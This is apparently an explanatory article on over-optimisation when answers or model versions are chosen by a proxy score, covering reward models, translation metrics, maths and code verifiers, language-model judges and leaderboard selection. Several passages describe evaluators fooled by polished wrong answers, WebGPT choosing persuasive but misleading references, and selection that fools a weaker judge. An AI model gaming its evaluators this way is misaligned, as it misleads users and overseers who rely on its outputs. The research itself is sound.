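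With ROUGE, the summaries stopped improving sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models, and then got worse much faster. This is over-optimisation measured by human judgement rather than by a gold model.

ROUGE does badly partly because it rewards similarity to a reference summary, and the references were not especially good. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the references 61% of the time. Once candidates are better than the reference, similarity to it is no longer a sign of quality. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from models trained only to imitate human summaries, but on only about 50% of pairs from the better model, which is no better than chance. The reward models agreed with labellers on 62% of the better model's pairs.

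The reward models also had the advantage of training on comparisons that included summaries earlier reward models had selected from as many as 512 candidates. People had therefore already marked down some of the answers that selection by score tends to pick. The proxies in the 2022 experiment learned only from unselected answers. This difference may be why the reward models for summaries held up so well, but Stiennon and colleagues did not compare reward models trained with and without selected summaries.

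They also trained models against an earlier version of the reward model, with varying strength, and had labellers judge the summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until higher predicted preference went with lower actual preference. This result concerns training rather than selection, but at the same average proxy score, labellers found summaries from training and from best-of-n about equally good, even though training had moved the model further from where it started. Gao and colleagues later found much the same using a gold model in place of the labellers, which is some evidence that the synthetic setup reflects human judgements.

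### The best of 64 web searches

ROUGE is even less useful for long answers, because there are many good ways to respond. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) therefore relied on human comparisons. Its largest model, with 175 billion parameters, searched the web, collected passages as references and wrote a paragraph-length answer. A reward model trained on about 16,000 comparisons then scored 64 attempts, and the highest-scoring one was used.

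| Best-of-64 answer compared with | People preferred best-of-64 |
| --- | --- |
| A single answer from the same model | 68% |
| An answer by a person using the same browser | 56% |
| The highest-voted answer on Reddit | 69% |

Only the first row isolates the effect of selection. The other two also depend on how good the model was to begin with. In the Reddit comparison, it's also hard to say what the raters were rewarding, because the answers differ in style and the raters had minimal instructions and saw no references.

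Reinforcement learning against the same reward model brought a smaller improvement, and people preferred the trained model's answers 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was little better than selection alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have been harder to over-optimise by selection because many of its training examples came from best-of-n systems, an advantage the reward models for summaries also had.

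At 64 samples, they reported no sign that quality was falling. A second reward model, trained on separate data, predicted people's preferences well as n grew. This is compatible with the fall in the synthetic experiments, because 64 samples amount to only about 3.2 nats, which is still short of the peak in the worked example. Limited compute was a reason to stop well before any such peak. For a fixed amount of computation per question, the best systems used 4 samples for a model with 760 million parameters, 16 for one with 13 billion and 64 for the largest.

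### Translations chosen by quality metrics

Machine translation has a longer history of reranking, and its newer metrics resemble reward models. COMET, for example, is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translation quality. Its scores match human ratings better than BLEU scores do, so one would expect selecting translations with COMET to give better results too.

*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) tested this on about 2,000 German and English sentences. COMET needs a reference translation, so the paper used a variant of best-of-n called minimum Bayes risk decoding. The model generates 100 translations, COMET scores each one using the others as references, and the method selects the translation with the highest average score. Because a candidate's proxy score depends on the other candidates,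 the formulas for plain best-of-n do not apply exactly.

The researchers noticed that the translations COMET scored highest often contained wrong numbers and names. In one example, a musician left a band in 1970 according to the German source but in 1980 according to the top-scoring translation. They then counted such errors across the test set. The name scores measure how closely people's names matched the reference, with 100 being a perfect match.

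| Metric used to choose | Numbers translated wrongly | Name score, English to German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 4.4% | 62.5 |
| chrF++ (overlap of characters and words) | 4.6% | 62.4 |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% | 54.2 |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% | 53.3 |

A second human translation had a name score of 77.7. In the other direction, from German to English, the 2020 COMET did about as well as BLEU on names, so the weakness is not uniform. The candidates cannot explain the errors, since all four metrics chose among the same ones. In several cases that Amrhein and Sennrich checked by hand, most of the 100 translations had the right number, but COMET gave the highest score to one with the wrong number.

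An earlier test did not reveal COMET's weakness with wrong numbers. Evaluators gave COMET a correct human translation and a copy with the numbers swapped, and it mostly scored the correct one higher. In a real set of candidates, however, the translation with the right number may have a clumsy phrase elsewhere, and COMET penalised clumsiness more heavily than a wrong date. Retraining COMET on additional synthetic examples reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. For translation into German, the score for names rose from 54.2 to 60.5, still below the scores for the two simpler metrics.

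More recent work had people judge whole translations. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to write 128 translations of each passage and chose among them with one metric at a time. They compared the chosen translations with Gemini's greedy translation, which is made by always taking the most probable next piece of text. One of the metrics, MetricX-QE, scores a translation against the source text alone, so choosing with it is plain best-of-128.

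| Metric used to grade | Greedy translation | Best of 128 by MetricX-QE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| COMET22 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 49.3 |

As expected, the improvement is largest on the metric used to choose the translations. It is also large on MetricX, a close relative of that metric, and smaller on XCOMET-XXL, which belongs to a different family of neural metrics. Researchers had often assumed that grading with a different metric would expose any false gains. Scores on chrF do fall, but a good translation in unusual words also scores lower on chrF, so the decline doesn't establish whether the gains are false.

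Human raters then marked the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, and the same rater handled every version of a passage. Translations chosen by a single metric were no better overall than the greedy ones, even though they scored higher and 128 times as many translations were generated. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that the metrics favour fluent but inaccurate translations, which would be consistent with the wrong dates and names. Choosing the candidate with the best average rank across several metrics did give better translations than greedy decoding.

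The raters judged only one value of n, so this result does not prove over-optimisation. The selected translations may well have been better than a random sample, which is often worse than a greedy translation. The result also conflicts with several earlier human studies, cited in the same paper, in which raters preferred translations chosen by a metric to greedy ones. Perhaps selection improves translations less when the model is strong and modern, but nobody compared the old and new systems side by side.

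### When approval is the proxy

The tests with readers use human ratings in place of true quality. If the user wants an accurate answer, those ratings are also a proxy, and the reward model is a proxy for a proxy. Suppose the reward model's score correlates at 0.8 with readers' approval, approval correlates at 0.6 with correctness, and the score is related to correctness only through approval. If all three are normally distributed, best-of-64 raises approval by 1.9 standard deviations and correctness by 1.1. A study that asked readers for their preference would report the larger number. If raters also like something that makes answers less accurate, approval can rise while correctness falls, and the ratings alone can't be used to detect this.

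Raters sometimes prefer the less accurate text. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of two summaries of a Reddit post by a bride anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Four of seven labellers preferred the summary that covered most of the post but wrongly claimed that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other summary was entirely accurate but missed the general point. The researchers picked this example to illustrate a hard choice, so it doesn't show how often this happens, and a reader might reasonably want the fuller summary anyway.

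More worryingly, an earlier project used human feedback to train models to write summaries, and the labellers liked the results but the researchers judged them fairly poor. This is a training result, but the error was in the labels, so a reward model fitted to them would carry the same error into best-of-n.

Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving labellers detailed instructions, answering their questions and checking their work throughout. The labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). This approach works when the researchers can recognise a good answer themselves. They can easily check a summary of a Reddit post against the post, but an expert may need hours to check a claim about medicine or history.

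WebGPT's references were meant to make such claims easier to check, since a rater can compare a sentence with the passage it cites. But Nakano and colleagues found that labellers had trouble spotting subtle fabrications, so they did not directly test whether WebGPT made fewer of them than GPT-3. They also warn that their method encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even when these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. Selection adds to the problem, because 64 attempts produce up to 64 sets of references and the reward model gives the most persuasive set the highest score.

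## Evidence from mathematics and code

A school arithmetic problem has one right answer, and researchers can run a program on test cases to see whether it works. In both fields, they can therefore count how many selected answers are correct without a gold reward model or human raters.

### A verifier for school mathematics

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that each take two to eight steps. They trained a GPT-3 model on 7,500 of the problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and marked a solution correct if its final answer was right. They then trained a second GPT-3 model, the verifier, to predict these marks and used it for best-of-100 on the test problems.

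Choosing outputs with a verifier improved results about as much as making the base model 30 times larger, but it brought no benefit when the training set had too few problems.

With models of 6 billion parameters, the share of problems solved rose as the number of samples, n, grew to 400 and then started to fall. At n = 400, the effect of one more sample depends mainly on answers near the 99.75th percentile of the verifier's ranking. The ranking was therefore useful, on balance, up to about that point and misleading above it. Huang and colleagues later found the same rise and fall in school mathematics.

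Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier." Nobody wrote those solutions to fool it, so in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification this looks more like extremal failure than adversarial failure. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large base model with a small verifier did much better than a small base model with a large verifier, and that a verifier much smaller than the base model was still remarkably effective. They infer that the verifier may often rely on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning. This could explain the failure, because a verifier that relies on such cues can separate most good solutions from most bad ones and still give a very high score to a rare wrong solution that has all of them.

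### Having a correct answer and picking it

Best-of-n can only return a correct answer if the base model has produced one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) call the share of problems with at least one correct sample *coverage*. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then n samples include a correct one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, this probability is 9.5% with 100 samples and practically 100% with 10,000. The evaluator then has to pick one of about ten correct solutions among the 10,000.

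Brown and colleagues used two Llama 3 models to generate 10,000 solutions to each of 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a harder set. They compared coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, with the accuracy of three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, best-of-n with a reward model, and a vote weighted by reward-model scores. For the smaller Llama model on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose from 40.5% to 41.4%, or about one more problem in 128.

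All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples. This is not over-optimisation, but it wastes almost all of the extra computation. The model could produce a correct solution to more than half of the problems that the system got wrong.

Majority voting uses an answer's popularity as a proxy for its correctness, so it fails on problems where the model's most common answer is wrong. Its accuracy therefore levels off as samples are added. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that this accuracy approaches a limit that depends only on how often the model gives each answer and, if a reward model weights the votes, on the reward model's scores. More samples can even make voting less accurate. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, and each other answer rarely. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over thousands of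 samples is almost always wrong.

Brown and colleagues also checked whether the rare correct answers were lucky guesses, which a verifier could not tell from wrong answers by reading the reasoning. They read 105 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers and judged the reasoning valid in 96. Even on problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions had valid reasoning, and three of the other four came from a problem whose official answer was wrong. A better verifier could therefore have used the reasoning to identify rare correct answers.

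Coverage is probably a less realistic target for much weaker models. Pythia-160M, about fifty times smaller than the smaller Llama, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample but covered 57% with 10,000. Many MATH answers are short numbers, so some of the correct answers were probably guesses, which a verifier that checks reasoning should reject.

For code, Brown and colleagues used each benchmark's own tests to identify correct samples. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. Because the same tests were used to select and grade the samples, the 56% is coverage, the share of issues that at least one attempt resolved. A developer with a new bug does not have those tests. In their price comparison, five attempts by DeepSeek's model resolved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80, while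 one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 26.7% for $51. The 29.6% is also coverage, so the cheaper option is better only if there is a reliable way to choose among the five attempts.

The tests themselves had faults. In 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, running the tests twice on the same code could give different results. With 250 attempts, incorrect code has many chances to pass by luck, though excluding these problems gave similar results. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

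### The ceiling set by false positives

Suppose a verifier only accepts or rejects, and the system returns a random accepted answer. Let p be the probability that the base model is right, and suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. Then

P(correct | accepted) = p / (p + (1 − p) · f).

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the verifier accepts at least one, but it does not change the probability that an accepted answer is correct. The system's success rate can therefore never exceed that probability. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, use this limit to argue against expecting a weak model to match a strong one given enough samples.

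Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. If the base model is right 20% of the time, then out of 100 answers the verifier accepts, on average, the 20 right ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. The ceiling on accuracy is therefore 20/28, or 71%. If the base model is right only 5% of the time, it accepts 5 right answers and 9.5 wrong ones, and the ceiling falls to 34%.

| Samples | Model right 20% of the time | With a perfect verifier | Model right 5% of the time | With a perfect verifier |
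| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 58% | 67% | 19% | 23% |
| 20 | 71% | 99% | 33% | 64% |
| 100 | 71% | 100% | 34% | 99% |

With five samples the false positives cost the weaker model only four percentage points. With 100 they cost it 65.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1/f, which is 10 here. The stronger model's odds go from 1:4 to 10:4, or 71%, and the weaker model's go from 1:19 to 10:19. Harder problems need a stricter verifier to reach the same accuracy, so the weaker model would need one that accepts only about 2% of wrong answers to reach 71%.

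When a verifier also rejects some right answers, the odds that an accepted answer is right are the original odds multiplied by t/f, where t is the share of right answers it accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If f is zero, rejecting right answers only increases the number of samples needed. Otherwise, it also lowers the maximum accuracy that more sampling can reach.

On a single problem, quality under this kind of verifier levels off but never declines. All accepted answers tie for the highest score, so the quality curve is flat across them, at the ceiling. A proof checker has f = 0, so its ceiling is 100% as long as the formal statement matches the intended question.

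### Testing the ceiling on short programs

HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming tasks, each with a few unit tests. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ keep the tasks and add many more tests. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to measure correctness, so a false positive was a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. They generated at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval+ and 50 per task for MBPP+, using GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 models, Cohere's Command models and others.

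Models that were right less often on a single attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted, and the relationship was nearly linear across model families. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples, because their accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's unchecked ones.

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that pass because the tests have gaps. A simpler explanation follows from the formula. A model that is right less often has a lower ceiling, even if the tests let through the same share of each model's wrong programs. Both explanations could be true, and the straight line alone is not enough to tell them apart.

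The effect came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests for those tasks would remove much of it. The experiment assumes that a program is correct if it passes the extended tests. If some of those programs are wrong, the true ceilings are even lower.

Stroebl and colleagues read ten false positives. One program was meant to pick the positive numbers out of a list but converted decimals to whole numbers, a bug that went undetected because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Others failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. A programmer would also miss bugs like these after a quick trial.

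In a separate test, the prompts asked for features that make code readable, such as names in a given style, comments and short lines. For every model and every measure, false positives (programs that passed only the original tests) followed these instructions less often than fully correct programs did. The code in a false positive therefore tends to be harder to read, which makes the bug harder to find.

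### When a wrong answer costs something

A wrong program that passes its tests can be worse than no program, because someone may use it. When it is, drawing more samples has a downside even if the computation is free, because problems differ in difficulty.

Suppose half of the problems are easy, with the base model right 80% of the time, and half are hard, with the model right 2% of the time. The verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. The system returns the first answer the verifier accepts, or nothing if the verifier rejects all n samples. A right answer scores 1 and returning nothing scores 0.

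| n | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Nothing accepted | Net value if an error costs 1 | Net value if an error costs 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41% | 6% | 53% | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 49% | 10% | 41% | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 53% | 21% | 27% | 0.32 | −0.30 |
| 20 | 57% | 39% | 4% | 0.17 | −1.01 |

Nearly all the easy problems are finished after two samples. Later samples go to the hard problems, where 83% of accepted answers are wrong. A developer who counted only correct answers would still keep adding samples, because the share of correct answers rises in every row. The best n is 2 if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, and 1 if it does four times as much harm. If it does eight times as much, the user would do better not to use the system.

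Stroebl and colleagues measured the same trade-off with real programs. They generated 200 programs for each HumanEval task, put them in random order 1,000 times, and calculated the average value at each n for error penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. At a penalty of 4, the best n was 5 or less for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison, and at high enough penalties it was zero.

These numbers varied between models. With Llama 3.1 70B, the share of false positives rose steeply with n. It rose much more slowly with the Code Llama and Command models, so their best n was much higher when the penalty for errors was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The right penalty also depends on how the code will be used. A wrong line in a script that its author will read and run once does little harm, while the same mistake in security software might let in an attacker.

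### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

Unit tests pass or fail a program, but a reward model ranks every answer, so true quality can fall as n grows even on a single problem. Gui and colleagues looked for this decline in public data. For each task, the data contain 32 answers to each of about 500 prompts. Four models from 2024 wrote the answers: Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. The five tasks were MATH, the science questions of GPQA, the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, the programming tasks of MBPP+, and IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. Thirteen reward models scored all the answers.

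In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the reward model's top four of 32 answers were worse than average. All six were on MBPP+, one of the five tasks.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairs ranked correctly | Best n | Loss from the best n to n = 32 (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
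| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |

The data clearly support the declines for Eurus, Nemotron, InternLM2-7B and Starling. The other two declines, for Skywork and the smaller InternLM2, could be due to chance.

The second column helps explain these failures. Three of the four clear failures came from reward models that chose the wrong program from a pair more often than the right one, and Eurus chose correctly only slightly more than half the time. The problem was therefore visible in overall ranking accuracy, although in theory an evaluator can rank most pairs correctly and still fail at the top of its range. Gui and colleagues report that ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures about as well as their own measure of the top scores.

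The highest-scoring wrong programs were more polished than other wrong programs. They were typically about 13% longer, with three more lines. They were slightly more likely to be valid Python and to contain a description of the function, and more likely to come with an explanation outside the code, but less likely to contain examples or checks. This fits the Skywork model's poor *RM-Bench* results on code when the bad answer had the better style. It is only a correlation, and Gui and colleagues do not claim that polish caused the high scores.

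The failures also depended on which model had written the programs. Eurus's top four programs were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B had written them, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku had. The other five reward models also helped with some base models and hurt with others. A developer who tests a reward model on one base model's code therefore can't assume it will work on another's.

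Gui and colleagues included a deliberately crude scorer based on length, and it failed on all five tasks. Their method could therefore detect failures outside code, which gives some support to the clean result for the other four tasks. However, when they looked at only the top two answers of 32, one combination on GPQA also turned negative.

A pool of 32 answers is also too small to show a decline like the one Cobbe and colleagues saw after n = 400. In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B for each of 500 MATH problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems, and scored them with four reward models of between 1 and 8 billion parameters. With the question and answer in the usual format, accuracy never clearly fell as n grew.

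One reward model, Tulu-3 8B, did fail on MATH when it received only the answer, presented as if a user had written it. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower by n = 256. The clear decline disappeared when the researchers restored the normal format and put "[Question omitted]" in place of the question. The missing question alone therefore doesn't explain the failure, and the unusual format probably contributed. A developer could accidentally cause a similar failure with a small change in how the software passes text to the reward model.

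### Language-model judges as rerankers

A general judge can reason about a program before giving a verdict, so it might seem better suited to code than a reward model. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each judge chose among ten answers to a prompt, nine of them random samples and one a greedy answer. The tasks covered mathematics, code and instruction following, and the answers came from eight base models.

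They measured how much of the possible gain each judge achieved:

h = (judge − greedy) / (perfect choice − greedy).

If the greedy answers are right 60% of the time and a perfect choice would be right 80%, a judge whose choices are right 62% has h = 0.1. Averaged over all tasks, h was 0.18 for the best judge, 0.11 for the best reward model and −0.19 for random choice. Random choice is negative because the greedy answer is usually better than a random sample. Four of the ten judges were also below zero. They chose better than chance, but a user would have got better answers by taking the greedy one.

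Most judges scored below zero on code, and larger judges did no better than smaller ones. On mathematics, most scored above zero, and judges helped more when they were large compared with the base model. But no judge reliably beat a majority vote on the two mathematics sets where voting was possible. The judges worked best when they compared answers in pairs, which takes 45 comparisons for ten answers, while a vote only requires counting.

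Judges appeared to help most on instruction following, but they helped on only one of the two instruction datasets. They improved results on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo grades the answers, but did not help on average on IFEval, where a program grades them. Part of the apparent benefit may therefore come from the judges and GPT-4 Turbo favoring similar answers.

Rating answers one at a time takes less computation than comparing them in pairs, but it worked badly because the judges were too lenient. On a scale from 1 to 5, the most lenient judges often gave all ten answers the same high score, so the choice among them was random. Zhou and colleagues also read more than 100 of the judges' critiques and found that the judges sometimes praised wrong answers that were easy to follow and criticized correct ones for minor points of style.

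Standard benchmarks were little help in predicting how much worse some judges would be at reranking. On RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models and judges, an 8-billion-parameter judge was only about 4 percentage points behind its 70-billion-parameter version. As rerankers, the smaller scored 0.04 and the larger 0.18. Zhou and colleagues think this is because RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so a judge can often tell the better one by its style. In reranking, all the candidates come from the same model and look much more alike.

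### Verifiers for coding agents

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits code in a software project over many steps, and ends with a patch. Verifiers for these agents are mainly of two kinds. One runs tests on the patch, and the other is a trained model that reads the record of the agent's work and estimates the chance that the patch is correct.

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of verifier on SWE-bench Verified, using an agent based on a 32-billion-parameter model. A single attempt resolved 34.4% of the issues, and 26 attempts included a correct patch for 64.4%. When either kind of verifier was used alone to choose a patch, the success rate levelled off at 42–43%, a little over a quarter of the possible gain. Using both together raised it to 51%, more than half of the possible gain.

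Combining the two verifiers helped because they fail in different ways. A second agent wrote the tests after looking at the project, but the tests often couldn't separate right patches from wrong ones because many of both passed the same number of tests. The trained verifier separated them better, but Jain and colleagues found that it often relied on style and could weigh the agent's written reasoning more heavily than the patch itself. A wrong patch with a confident explanation may therefore score well.

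Such a verifier can help or harm depending on how much training data it had. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers on between 500 and 100,000 records of agents' attempts and had each choose among up to 32 attempts per issue. Verifiers trained on more than 20,000 records generally gave better results when they had more attempts to choose from, but some trained on fewer than 5,000 gave worse results. Shum and colleagues attribute the decline to attempts unlike those in the training data. Such attempts are more likely to appear in a larger set, and one wrong patch with a mistakenly high score is enough to make the verifier choose wrongly.

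Shum and colleagues' final verifier raised the share of issues resolved by Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%, and by the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0%. These base models are much stronger than those in the five-task test, and selection still helped them on real software issues. The failures on MBPP+ are therefore not a reason to abandon learned evaluators for code in general. Whether an issue counts as resolved depends partly on the benchmark's tests, and they note that tests taken from real projects are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue.

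A verifier that selects well can still be a poor guide for training. Two early versions of a verifier improved selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When used as rewards in reinforcement learning, one produced steady improvement and the other caused training to collapse. The version that caused the collapse often gave high scores to failed attempts and low scores to successful ones. Such errors matter more in training, which uses the score of every attempt, than in selection, which only needs the right attempt to rank first.

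### Errors that a weaker judge would miss

The researchers could detect the declines on GSM8K and MBPP+ because they had answer keys and tests. A developer without these might ask a less capable judge, human or machine, whether the selected answers are still good. Such a judge may notice little of the decline, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a weaker judge's approval of a solution and the solution's correctness follow standard normal distributions with a correlation of 0.5. An evaluator's score is (1 − w) times the judge's approval minus w times correctness, so it matches the judge's approval except that it slightly favors wrong solutions. The table gives the averages for best-of-64, in standard deviations above a random solution.

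| Weight w against correctness | Weaker judge's approval | Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.34 | 1.17 |
| 0.1 | 2.33 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 2.28 | 0.65 |
| 1/3 | 2.03 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.77 | −0.44 |

At w = 0.2, the gain in correctness from selection has fallen by almost half, while the judge's approval has fallen by only 3%. At w = 1/3, selection no longer improves correctness, but the judge still rates the selected solutions two standard deviations above average.

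The difference arises because selecting by the judge's own opinion already gives the highest possible approval, and small changes near a maximum have little effect. For small w, the loss of approval therefore grows with the square of w, while the loss of correctness grows in proportion to w. An evaluator that accidentally prefers a certain kind of mistake has the same effect as one designed to mislead.

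A developer using the weaker judge's ratings would have to test each evaluator on more than 10,000 prompts to detect the change from w = 0 to w = 0.1 with a margin of two standard errors. With a direct measure of correctness, about 150 prompts would be enough.

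## Choosing a whole model by a leaderboard or user ratings

Developers usually train several versions of a model, varying the data mixture, settings and random seed. They score each version on a benchmark or in a trial with users, and often release the one that scores highest. This is best-of-n applied to model versions instead of answers. Developers choose once, not for every question, so if the score is misleading, every user gets the wrong version.

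The errors also behave differently. A version's score is an average over hundreds of questions or thousands of votes, so the sampling error, which depends on which questions or voters came up, is close to normally distributed and shrinks with more questions. But an error that recurs on most questions, such as voters' taste for a certain style, does not average out.

### Twenty-seven equally good versions

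If a developer tests 27 versions of equal quality and their scores have independent normal errors, the best score overstates quality by about two standard errors on average, because the highest of 27 normal draws averages 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. On a 500-question benchmark, versions that answer 70% correctly have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the best of the 27 scores about 74% on average.

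Picking the top-scoring version doesn't hurt the developer's own users, because the versions are equally good, but it misleads people comparing developers. Suppose a rival submits one model that is better by one standard error. A single version from the first developer would outscore it 24% of the time, but the best of 27 would outscore it 81% of the time.

Versions of one model make many of the same mistakes on the same questions. If their errors have correlation ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in two ways for five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model. The correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, which would reduce the overstatement from 2.0 standard errors to 0.6. The correlation between the versions' overall scores was 0.46, which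 would reduce it only to 1.5.

The second figure is the relevant one because a leaderboard ranks overall scores. The overall score here was the plain average of two benchmarks, GSM8K with 1,319 questions and the multiple-choice test MMLU with 14,042. GSM8K accounted for 91% of the score's sampling variance, and the versions' errors were much less alike on it. However, the 0.46 correlation is based on treating the questions as independent draws. When Yang and Chen treated each MMLU subject as a block, the correlation rose to 0.92.

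### Versions that really differ

If some versions are better than others, testing more of them helps users as well as inflating the score. Let true quality vary between versions with standard deviation τ, and let the standard error be σ. For normal distributions and 27 versions, the winner is better than the average version by

2τ² / √(τ² + σ²),

and its score overstates its own quality by

2σ² / √(τ² + σ²).

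| τ, in standard errors | Winner's true gain | Overstatement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

A developer can remove this overstatement by scoring the winner again on new questions, since the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over.

Retesting on new questions does not remove the effect of style. Versions built from one base model may know much the same things but differ in tone and layout. Suppose that substance, style and sampling error independently affect scores on a leaderboard where people vote, with standard deviations of 5, 10 and 10 points. The highest-scoring of 27 versions would typically score about 30 points above average, with 3.3 points coming from substance and 13.3 each from style and sampling error. New votes from similar people would remove only the part due to sampling error. If the style voters like makes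 answers less useful, the winner may be worse than the average version.

### How much the top of a leaderboard overstates

A public leaderboard also selects among models from different developers. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the resulting winner's curse on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random subset of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again, and compared the winner's score on the subset with its score on all the tasks. The average excess of the subset score over the full score, scaled down to account for the full benchmark's larger size, estimates how much of the published top score is due to luck.

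The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. As a check, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

On SWE-bench Verified, two models tied for first among 173 entries at 79.2%, a score overstated by an estimated 0.9 points. This is well below two standard errors, which is expected when many entries are clearly weaker and the strong ones tend to fail on the same tasks. But it is large compared with the gaps between leaders. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points, and Xu and colleagues could not confidently separate the top 13 models.

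Their correction covers only the models on the board, not versions that a developer tested privately and dropped. Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden versions there could be before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. Of the 394 leads they examined between neighbouring models from different providers on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, only three were significant even assuming no hidden versions. The top model's lead would remain significant with 13 to 17 hidden versions in the scenarios they consider most useful as illustrations, but with 27 only if the versions' scores correlated at about 0.69 or more. Ordinary sampling error is therefore enough to make the order of most neighbouring models unreliable, and private selection matters for the few leads that look solid.

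### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Yang and Chen took the number 27 from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena. Users of the site enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests, turns the votes into a score for each language model. A model with a 50-point lead over another wins about 57% of the votes between them.

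Providers could test unreleased models on the site under code names, and the public leaderboard showed only the models they released. To count the private ones, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 to Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. A separate leaderboard for models that read images had another 16 from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43.

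These counts are approximate, because a model can be wrong about its origin and 14 private models gave no usable answer. The 27 models may not all have been candidates for the same release. The period coincided with Meta's launch, so other providers may have tested as many models at other times. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say their experience submitting models there prompted the study.

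The researchers could not see the private scores, so they ran a small experiment. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both finalists by Cohere's internal measures, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

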